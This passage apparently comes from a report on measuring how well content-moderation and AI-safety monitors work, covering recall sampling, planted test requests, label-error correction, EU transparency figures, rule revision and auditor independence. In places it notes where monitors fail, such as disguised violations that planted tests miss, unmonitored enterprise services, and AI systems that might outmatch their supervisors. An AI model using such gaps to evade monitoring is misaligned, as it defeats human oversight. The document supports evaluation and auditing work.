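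Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested a way to estimate a filter's recall, the share of toxic comments it catches. They used 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. Their crude filter, built from ten keywords, had nearly 95% accuracy and 58% precision, but its recall was only 33%. They then estimated that recall as a company would have to, without knowing the labels in advance. They sorted the comments the filter had not flagged by a classifier's score into groups of equal size, labelled a few from each, and spent the remaining labels on the groups where the labels varied most. At best, this halved the number of labels needed.

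With a bad risk score, this method needs more labels, but the estimate is not biased, because people give the verdicts and the weights depend only on how the sample was drawn. Wei and colleagues also applied it to personal attacks on six Reddit forums, where it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels. Even if every comment the moderators removed was a personal attack, they removed only about 10% of the attacks on the politics forum, compared with 84% on the legal advice forum.

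The method is least reliable for sessions with low scores. In the example, even if no violation is found in 5,000 of those sessions, there could still be as many as about 5,900 misses among the 9.9 million. A single violation there would have added almost 2,000 to the estimate. The method therefore estimates misses precisely when they look somewhat suspicious, but poorly when users have learned to look innocent.

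### Planted violations

A provider can also create the violations itself. Suppose testers send 200 forbidden requests from ordinary-looking accounts, and the monitor flags 180. Its recall on these tests is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 93%. This works however rare real violations are, so it suits severe ones that a random sample would almost never contain. The testers can also follow each flag to see whether a reviewer upheld it and how long that took. They can use harmless requests to test the rest of the process, including whether the provider restores an account after a reviewer clears it, which Discord failed to do.

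But the 90% applies only to violations that the testers thought of. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 plainly worded violations in real traffic, but only 10 of 100 disguised ones. Its real recall is 50%, but tests that use only plainly worded violations would still show 90%. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the technique that took Fable 5 offline has the same limitation. Planted tests also can't measure prevalence, since the testers decide how many violations to send.

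Engineers who can see the tests may tune the monitor to them, so someone else should hold the tests. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has considered independent performance tests for detection technology and concluded that it, or a third party it appointed, would have to obtain and maintain the test data. A few people at the provider still need to know which accounts are tests, or staff could report an invented crime to the police.

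### Correcting for wrong labels

Sampling also depends on the people or models who supply the reference labels, and they make mistakes. Let r be the labeller's recall and f the labeller's false-positive rate. The share of sessions that the labeller marks as violations is then

measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

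true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a labeller with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% marks 0.19% of sessions as violations. The true share of violations is (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.1%. Slightly more than half of the marked sessions are labelling errors.

The correction is very sensitive to f, the labeller's false-positive rate. If f is 0.15%, the true share is about 0.04%, and if f is 0.2%, the formula gives a negative number. Checking the labeller on 25,000 permitted sessions would narrow an estimated f of 0.1% to a range of about 0.06% to 0.14%. The corrected share could then also be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.14%, before allowing for chance in the sample itself.

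False positives by the labeller can also make a good monitor look terrible. If the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of 10 million unflagged sessions as violations, the monitor appears to have missed 10,000 violations, and a true recall of 90% would show up as less than 1%. A specialist can correct this by checking a sample, since a labeller with these error rates would mark only 10 or 20 sessions in 10,000, few enough to reread them all. Rereading those sessions doesn't reveal the violations that the labeller missed. If the labeller is a model related to the monitor, it may miss the same violations, and the monitor's recall will appear higher than it is.

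### Pinterest's daily estimate

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has used daily for more than a year. The system combines weighted sampling with labels from a language model to measure the share of views that went to violating content, so a violating image counts more the more often people view it.

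Each day, software draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score. A small constant added to the score ensures that even the most innocent-looking item can be drawn. The system then undoes the weighting with the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator:

prevalence = sum of (views ÷ chance of selection) over sampled violations / the same sum over all sampled items

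Suppose a sample contains two images with 1,000 views each. One violates the policy and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection on each draw, so it counts as 1 million views. The other is harmless and had a 1 in 100,000 chance, so it counts as 100 million. Half of the sample violates the policy, but the estimated prevalence is 1 / 101, or about 1%.

For the same number of labels, this method put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as weighting by views alone. In a simulation, relying more heavily on the risk score by raising it to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider, because a few items with very large weights dominated the result. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average.

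A language model labels the sample using a version of the policy that specialists have reviewed. Before Pinterest uses the model for a policy, staff compare its labels with the majority verdict of three human reviewers and with cases that specialists have decided. Afterwards, people relabel a random part of each sample. They draw that part with the same weights as the full sample because the model may make more mistakes on popular or risky content, and a convenient set of test cases would not show this.

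Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected prevalence estimate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the model's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model disagrees with people enough that the difference could be mistaken for a real trend. For rare violations, labelling errors mostly raise the estimate, so staff distrust a sudden rise until they have rerun the labels and specialists have checked the most influential cases. Changing the model can also change the estimate. For one policy, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above it.

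The method becomes unreliable for very rare categories. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day per policy and can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next, but it keeps secret how common those violations are. At the AI provider with 1 violation per 100,000 sessions, 100,000 random labels would find about one violation a day. An elevenfold improvement would raise that to 11, and the daily estimate could still be off by about 60% either way. Pooling a week of samples would cut this error to about 22%, but only if the labels were perfect. A labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would make the uncorrected estimate about 11 times too high.

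Pinterest also has an easier task in one respect, because it measures content that other people have seen, while an AI provider would have to sample private conversations.

### What an outside auditor should request

An auditor who receives only a precision and a recall figure can do little with them. These records would make it possible to check the figures:

| Record | What the auditor can check |
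|---|---|
| Every version of the policy, with dates | Whether violations fell because users changed or because the rule did |
| Thresholds and monitor versions, with dates | Whether precision rose because the provider flagged fewer cases |
| The sampling method, with each case's chance of selection | Whether the estimate is correct, and which traffic could never be selected |
| The labellers' instructions, agreement and error rates | How far wrong labels could have moved the result |
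| Errors by language and user group, with the number of cases | Whether a good average hides a group that the monitor treats badly |
| Results for each period, with old and new methods run together after a change | Whether a trend is real |
| Raw cases, both flagged and unflagged | Whether the auditor would reach the same verdicts |

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 95% of sessions are in English, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 5% are in other languages, with a rate of 2%. The overall rate is low, at just under 0.2%, but people who write in other languages are 20 times as likely to get a false flag. The auditor needs each group's rate and the number of labelled cases behind it, because 50 cases in a language are far too few to estimate a rate of 2% reliably. Providers often don't know which groups their users belong to, so an auditor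 may have to use a substitute such as country, or test the monitor with the same request in several languages.

The most important thing to know about a sampling method is which conversations it leaves out. If a provider stores no conversations from the services it sells to its largest business customers, its recall figure doesn't apply to those services, and people who want to avoid the monitor have a reason to use them.

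The auditor should choose the raw cases at random, because a provider could choose easy ones. To protect users, the auditor can read the cases on the provider's computers, with names removed and no way to copy the text. But removing too much can make a case impossible to judge. In the hospital case, a reviewer who couldn't see the hospital's name or the letter from its management couldn't tell a security drill from an attack.

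Pinterest already keeps much of this material. For each daily run, it stores the sampled items, their weights, the labels and the versions of the policy, prompt and model. But auditors can't count on every company to give them access voluntarily. TikTok did not sign up to a measure in the EU's disinformation code that would give independent auditors access to confirm what companies report about disinformation and advertising money.

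### Error figures under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the Act doesn't specify which measure to use, whose labels to treat as correct or which content to test. A company could measure recall over everything visible on its site or only over posts users had reported, and pick whichever result made it look better.

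*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires accuracy, precision and recall to be reported in a common template. But its instructions specify the three measures "for automatically removed content" and give no method for sampling or labelling. Precision can be measured from removed content alone, but recall also depends on the missed violations, which are still online.

The first reports in the new format cover July to December 2025. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in that period, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of these decisions as accurate. If this precision holds for all the automated removals, about 2.5 million of them were wrong.

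Whether 97.6% is a fair estimate of precision depends on how TikTok confirmed the decisions. If people rechecked a random sample, it is. If TikTok counted a removal as correct because nobody successfully appealed it, the figure is too high, since many users never appeal. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8%, twice the error rate implied by the EU figure. The two populations differ, so this doesn't disprove the 97.6%, but it is a good reason to ask TikTok for its method.

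The 97.6% accuracy rate also can't be compared with earlier ones, because the report template changed and TikTok included comments in its removals for the first time. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave a rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, so a direct comparison would suggest that the share of errors had tripled.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for the eight largest social media platforms. These are five of them, with YouTube's advertisements listed separately:

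| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

TikTok's recall of 93.8% equals the share of violating content that its automated systems acted on, so TikTok probably calculated recall only over violations that it had already found, by software or by people. The accuracy figure supports this. Out of every 1,000 violations found, software would have removed 938 and people 62, and a precision of 97.6% implies that software also wrongly removed 23 permitted videos. Dividing 938 by the total of 1,023 gives 91.7%, almost exactly the reported accuracy. If TikTok had also counted the permitted videos that it correctly left alone, its accuracy would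 have been much closer to 100%.

Recall in this sense measures the share of removals made by software. If TikTok had overlooked another 112 million violations, its true recall would have been about 47%, but the published figure would still be 93.8%. The share may also rise without any improvement in the software, because fewer human moderators find fewer of the violations that software missed. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) puts the automated share of removals at 94.1% for the first half of 2026, when TikTok had about 41% fewer human moderators for the region than in October 2024.

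The other platforms may have used still other definitions. A recall of 0.15% on YouTube and 98.7% on X can hardly measure the same thing. Facebook's 52% may be the most informative recall figure in the table if the company searched for violations that its software had missed, but ranking the platforms by recall would put Facebook near the bottom. Facebook's accuracy of 100% is rounded.

The template also requires these measures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven and Pinterest gave none. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, but readers can't tell from a figure for Belgium whether the software makes more mistakes in Dutch than in French.

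### Two disclosures that should match

Platforms also have to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database run by the European Commission. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that the new report template uses the same categories as the database, so outsiders can check the reports against it. Trujillo and colleagues did this with 630 million records from the second half of 2025.

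Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own reports, counting actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service. Facebook's numbers were close, with 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. TikTok had 169 million in the database and 259 million in its report. For users' content on YouTube, the database held 170,000 actions and the report 30 million. X reported almost 21 million, none of which appeared in the database. Late filing may explain a little of the mismatch, since TikTok's typical record arrived 17.6 days after the decision and X's 30.9 days after. The researchers suspect that some companies have separate teams preparing the two disclosures.

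Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database records as fully automated. An outsider who doesn't know which decisions were automated can't tell which ones a precision figure covers.

None of these mismatches proves that a published error rate is wrong. Researchers can't use the database to find out, because its records describe each decision without including the content. They can count TikTok's removals, for example, but can't judge whether a particular removal was correct. The largest services also undergo yearly outside audits, which Scott and Jahangir (2026) have made searchable in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Even so, outsiders can't check a public precision figure unless the sampling method is published too.

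The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI has to publish these reports for ChatGPT at least every six months. The template was written largely for posts and removals, but a chatbot's provider mostly refuses requests and closes accounts. OpenAI will have to decide whether a refusal counts as a moderation measure, and its error rates will depend heavily on that decision.

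## Using monitoring results to change the rules

Once a provider has measured its monitor's errors, it has to decide whether to fix the monitor or the rule. If the monitor misapplies a clear rule, engineers can retrain the monitor. If specialists disagree about the same case, or agree on a verdict the provider never wanted, the rule needs to be revised.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes using a language model to refine content policies. Policy experts labelled a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labelled the same examples from the policy text without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differed, the experts prompted GPT-4 to explain its labels, clarified the policy and repeated the process until they were satisfied. OpenAI said this shortened a policy change from months to hours, but it published no error counts. A policy that works on a small set of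 examples can still fail on others, so later systems add more testing.

### One revision, step by step

The rule in the hospital case forbade messages that impersonate a real organisation to obtain passwords. Suppose the provider collects 4,000 past requests to which this rule might apply, including many that the monitor did not flag. Before anyone drafts a new rule, specialists label which requests the provider should forbid, so that they can't adjust the labels to suit a draft. The provider gives half of the requests to the system that proposes changes and keeps the other half, with 300 violations and 1,700 permitted requests, for testing. In the test half, the monitor wrongly flags 140 permitted requests and misses 60 violations.

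The system first groups the errors it can detect. Most of the false positives are security drills, and most of the misses are messages signed "IT support" that name no organisation. Some groups will need more evidence instead of better-worded rules. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation records from 24 Reddit forums and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Many disputes were about conduct such as trolling, where the user's intention is hard to judge, and almost half involved an automated decision.

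Next, the system identifies the clause behind each group. Here, the phrase "real organisation" is unclear, and the rule lacks an exception for drills. Without this step, a team may fix cases one at a time and contradict itself. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents whose policy did not settle whether an agent could combine permitted steps to get around a restriction. The maintainers changed the simulated users' requests instead of the policy, which made the workaround correct in one task and wrong in another. A single sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any later ones.

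A language model can then draft alternatives. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) introduces an agent that researches a subject on the web and writes moderation rules from a short description. In several subject areas, its rules worked about as well as sections written by experts. But the web can't tell the model how much risk this provider will accept in return for helping hospitals run drills, so people have to choose between drafts like these:

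| Rule | Permitted requests flagged, of 1,700 | Violations missed, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 140 | 60 |
| Draft A exempts anyone who says the message is for a drill | 50 | 105 |
| Draft B exempts only drills that the organisation has registered | 68 | 62 |
| Draft C adds to Draft B that a sender such as "IT support" counts as an organisation | 72 | 30 |

The counts come from replaying the test half under each draft. Staff treat a past drill as registered if the organisation later confirmed it. The replay has to include cases unrelated to the change because, as Lu and colleagues warn, even minor wording changes can alter a model's decisions on the same content. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a rule written for one group of labelling errors also corrected five errors of another kind, but such side effects can just as easily be harmful.

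Draft C reduces errors from 200 to 102. It corrects 114 errors and creates 16 new ones (12 false positives and 4 misses). Whoever approves the change should read those 16 cases, because the totals don't show who would be worse off.

The provider should also judge a draft rule by the monitor's verdicts, not by how convincing its explanations are. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested how eight language-model and moderation systems, along with an older tool, handled slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Only the systems that read their policy from the prompt responded to changes in it, and even in those systems, explicit definitions changed the justifications more than the decisions.

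The provider now opens its register of drills and runs Draft C silently for two weeks. The monitor judges live requests under both rules, but only the current rule has any effect. Suppose the two versions disagree on 1,400 requests, and reviewers read all of them:

| | Requests | Real violations | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current rule flags them | 1,100 | 60 | 1,040 |
| Only Draft C flags them | 300 | 170 | 130 |

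Draft C would have produced 910 fewer false positives (1,040 − 130) and 110 fewer misses (170 − 60). Requests on which the versions agree add the same errors to both, so reviewers can skip them for this comparison. They would still need a random sample to estimate how many violations both versions miss. A silent run also can't show how users will react, so Draft A might look better in one than it would after violators learned to mention a drill.

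A person should make the final decision on a rule change. In *REPORT-OPS* (2026), which describes a reporting system for high-performance computing, the component that proposes a change cannot put it into effect. A person first accepts or rejects the proposal. Software then checks that an accepted change fixes at least 10% of the failures it was meant to fix, does no worse on related cases, and breaks at most 10% of cases that used to work. A provider would do better to also ask for approval after the tests, when the approver can see what the change would break.

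The provider should release the new rule to a small, random group of accounts first. A group of 1% of accounts would generate only about 14 of the disputed requests in two weeks, which is enough to reveal a serious malfunction but not to confirm the improvement. The provider also needs to keep the old rule, model and threshold, and to record which version produced each decision. Staff have to review suspensions made under the new rule separately, because restoring the old rule does not reverse them.

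The new errors then go into the test set for the next revision. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) describes a tool that works this way. When a user marks an answer as wrong and explains why, the tool generates similar cases for labelling. It tests each new instruction against the growing set. In a 16-person study, participants wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets with the tool than with a simpler version. The study did not measure errors in live use.

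### The August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology checks

Anthropic revised a rule on a much larger scale in August 2026, when it narrowed the classifier that had diverted most biology questions since Fable 5's launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. Engineers then wrote new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

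Since the change, Fable 5 has answered many more questions about lab results, symptoms and basic biology, and given doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Opus 5. Anthropic says this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The company's separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to other Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

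Anthropic gave no figure for misses, before or after the change. The 85% is a fall in fallbacks, which is not necessarily a fall in false positives. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests and the new one diverts 150 of them. The reported figure would be 85% whether the other 850 were all harmless or five of them were steps in a weapons project. Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have produced an 85% drop without making it any better at telling harmless from risky questions. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at this, but it also says it moved the boundary to let more requests through, and the published figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from each.

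Testing the classifier with the same forbidden requests before and after a rule change could show whether the change affected its ability to catch them. If testers sent 299 independent forbidden requests and the classifier caught every one, they could be 95% confident that it catches more than 99% of such requests. Anthropic could publish that result without revealing the requests.

Anthropic's decision to start with a broad rule and narrow it later is easier to defend, because nobody can take back dangerous instructions. The company estimates that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Users still complained loudly. Constantin reported that the excessive blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Such complaints, like appeals, reveal false positives but not violations the classifier missed.

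### How revisions can go wrong

Learning only from what the monitor flags can distort the rules further. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar problem in software used to decide where to send police. In the model, an officer visits one of two districts each day. An urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B, and a randomly drawn ball determines where the officer goes. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

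Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the chances are equal, the long-run split depends on luck and on the initial number of balls, so nobody can ever tell from the records that the districts are alike.

This result applies to the very long run. If A and B start with equal numbers of balls and have rates of 10% and 11%, B's total must grow roughly 2,000-fold before it is twice A's. With rates of 1% and 3%, a threefold increase is enough. The loop is therefore most dangerous when the rates differ substantially, or when software sends everyone to whichever district has the most records.

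The researchers also ran simulations with drug-crime data from Oakland, in which old records gradually expired. When police were split between the two busiest districts, the busiest should have received 56.7% of them, based on estimated drug use, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents made the split less extreme but still wrong. Giving less weight to crimes found in places where police often go brought the simulated split close to the true one. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the software discards 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. This correction relies on the same principle as Pinterest's weighted samples, but it assumes that officers find crimes at the true rate in each district.

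An AI provider may scan every session with a classifier, but its human reviewers mostly read the flagged ones. If the provider revises its rules using only violations confirmed in flagged sessions, it will keep refining the rules on, say, phishing, and may never learn about a kind of fraud that no rule covers. It therefore also has to review random samples of unflagged sessions and use what it finds to revise the rules.

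Organised groups can also get a rule changed in their favour. In the hospital example, a dozen appeals led to a new exception. The producer of fake news in Bangladesh had 29 accounts, enough to file twice that many appeals. Opponents of a permitted use could try to get a rule tightened by filing many reports against that use. A provider can reduce this risk by investigating appeals before changing a rule, however many it receives, and by checking whether the accounts behind them are linked. The replay on past cases also helps, because the group doesn't choose those cases.

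Small changes to a rule can add up to damage that no single change would do. *REPORT-OPS* allows a change to break up to 10% of the cases that worked before it. If five changes in a row each broke 10%, only 59% of the original cases (0.9^5) would still work. The requirement to do no worse on related cases would probably catch a decline that large, but only if those cases resembled the broken ones. Comparing each draft with the original rule, as well as with the latest one, would show the decline directly. The labels can drift too. Lee and Kahng cite earlier research showing that people change their standards as they see more of a model's answers. Specialists should occasionally relabel old cases without seeing the earlier verdicts.

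A system designed to reduce complaints would have chosen Draft A, which flags the fewest permitted requests but misses the most violations. Making the appeal form harder to find would also reduce complaints. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by three researchers at Meta (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), treats successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. A platform that sets a limit of 3% wrongful removals in advance and then reverses 47,000 out of 1 million has broken its limit, however few users appealed. This holds unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were not admissions of error, for example because the user supplied new evidence. A low number of reversals does not prove that the platform kept to its limit. The paper is theoretical and includes no test on real records. Complaints are therefore a good reason to revise the rules but a poor measure of whether the revision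 worked.

### A law that waits for a tool

Monitoring results could also determine when a law takes effect. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an automatability trigger, a clause that would delay a law until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

Their example is the law against exporting, without permission, the weights of models that could help people make pathogens. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that, for someone without advanced training, would either raise the chance of success by 50% or halve the cost. The law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable tool existed. The tool would have to:

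- decide whether a model is covered, with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% each
- be available to every regulated company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model
- produce a summary that a person can easily review

O'Keefe and Frazier offer these numbers as illustrations. The trigger would cap the cost for every company, while the usual exemptions for small developers only determine which companies pay. AI developers would also know from the trigger that there will be a market for such tools.

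Suppose companies submit 2,000 models and the law covers 10 of them. A tool that only just meets the standard would produce these results on average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 covered models | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,990 other models | 19.9 | 1,970.1 |

About 10 flags would be correct and 20 wrong. A regulator that treated a flag as a final decision would restrict twice as many harmless models as dangerous ones. If experts instead reviewed every flagged model, they would have 30 to examine rather than 2,000. The trigger is therefore reasonable for selecting models for review, which the required summary would help with, but too weak for restricting models automatically.

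The misses are more worrying than the false alarms because a company can't get a model's weights back once it has released them. If the tool's errors are independent, the chance that it clears at least one of the 10 covered models is 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). The same 1% limit applies to both kinds of error, although a needless review does far less harm than helping someone make a pathogen.

The Secretary would also have trouble confirming that a tool qualified. To be 95% sure that the false-negative rate is at most 1%, testers would need to try the tool on 299 covered models without a miss, but only 10 exist in this example. Testers could build more, but each would be a dangerous model, and versions of one model would not be independent tests. Someone would also have to establish by other means that each test model helps a novice, which currently takes human experts a great deal of work. A realistic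 trigger would have to accept weaker evidence about misses, and the text should specify what kind.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the law could take effect too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tool does. The companies best placed to build the tool might prefer not to have it, since finishing it would bring the law into force against them. A legislature could limit both problems by setting a date by which the law must take effect, with or without the tool, but companies would then lose the guarantee of low costs.

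### Letting AI systems write or adjust the rules

O'Keefe and Frazier leave the decision about the tool to an official. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) considers how much of such work officials and companies could hand over to AI. Caputo's model is administrative law, which governs public agencies. Legislatures give agencies power because they know more, but an agency may pursue its own aims. Courts that can't judge the science can still check whether an agency followed a fair process.

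Caputo draws several rules from this. People should delegate specific tasks under a principle clear enough to guide the decision. AI systems should consider all the evidence, take public comments into account, and give their real reasons. Some choices, such as the most critical risk thresholds, may need to stay with people or under their close supervision. In one of Caputo's examples, a company must decide when a model needs a full safety evaluation. An AI system does the research and proposes a threshold, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary.

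The argument for delegation is strongest where rules go out of date quickly. Evaders can change their methods within days, while an agency may take years to change a rule. Supporters say AI might also strengthen regulators' technical knowledge or help the public take part, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

Requiring reasons may protect the public less than Caputo hopes. In *Policy Over Purpose*, new definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions, and Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation of its models' attacks that relied on what the models had written. Caputo suggests that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings could eventually give better evidence than people's own accounts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a more basic objection. A legislature can delegate power to an agency because it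 can monitor the agency and take the power back. If an AI system understands its supervisors much better than they understand it, they may not notice when they should take power back from it.

Supervision can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as staff shortages. ProPublica reported that in December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed its staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. The presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work, but one employee recalled that the sample document lacked the regulation's actual text. At a later meeting, the department's general counsel said about the rules it needed, "We want good enough." The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to check the drafts.

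Two other agencies, the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, used a tool called SweetREX in decisions about regulations. According to Notice & Comment, staff had to give written reasons whenever they disagreed with its recommendations. Disagreeing therefore took more work than agreeing, so a high rate of agreement would not be evidence that the tool was right. An agency that wants real review could also require written reasons for accepting a recommendation. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

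Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, recommends treating language models like junior staff. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher argues that an agency should use them only as fast as its people can check the results, and should avoid tasks where checking takes as much work as doing the job. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but can't easily check a claim that it fits all of them. It is less clear whether summarising thousands of public comments is a suitable task, so Ascher suggests testing the model on comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own. Reviewers should also see the prompts, because models tend to produce the answers users want.

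By these standards, a regulator or provider could let an AI system adjust a threshold within narrow limits, say between 0.75 and 0.85. Staff could measure the effect on a random sample and reverse the change, provided the limits also capped how many accounts the system could suspend. Past cases can't determine how many false alarms to accept for each attack prevented. An official should make that choice in public, so that the people the errors would affect can object before the rule takes effect.

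## Checking the auditors

An official who lets software adjust a threshold relies on somebody's measurement of the result, and that measurement can be wrong. If a monitor needs an auditor because it makes mistakes, the auditor needs one for the same reason, and so on with no natural last step.

Checking the auditors, and then checking their checkers, takes less work than it sounds. If each level re-checks a random fifth of the work of the level below, the total work is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or at most 1.25 times the work of the first audit, however many levels there are. The bigger problem is that a mistake every checker makes will pass through every level, so another level helps only if it brings something the levels below it lack.

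Independent reference labels are one way to check auditors. A tester who plants a forbidden request knows the right verdict without asking any auditor. Random re-checks help because an auditor who can't predict the selection has to do every case properly. Published methods let outsiders repeat the work, including people with a motive to find faults. Liability makes a careless auditor pay for errors discovered years later. Even with these checks, someone has to make the final decision. A court or a regulator can also be wrong, but it has to give reasons in public, and a legislature can change its powers.

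### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits. For the plants in this study, a private firm visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, let each team audit at most 15 plants a year, and could strike off a firm for false reports, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

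Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants together with the regulator. A random half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
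- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, which made it possible to compare the two:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
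| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the change.

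Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and mostly at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so the others had little reason to clean up. The size of the average drop also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

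Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, although something else could have changed that year. The largest difference in pay was $350 per audit, less than the roughly $520 an auditor spent to do the work properly, so auditors probably also feared losing future work. The experiment was also short, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges could eventually collude with the auditors they check.

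Gujarat has since extended the reform. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, and plants pay a fixed fee.

### How far this carries over to AI

Auditors of AI providers face the same conflict of interest as auditors in other industries. A provider that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one, which gives an auditor that wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. Assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and repeating audits without warning would work against this in any industry.

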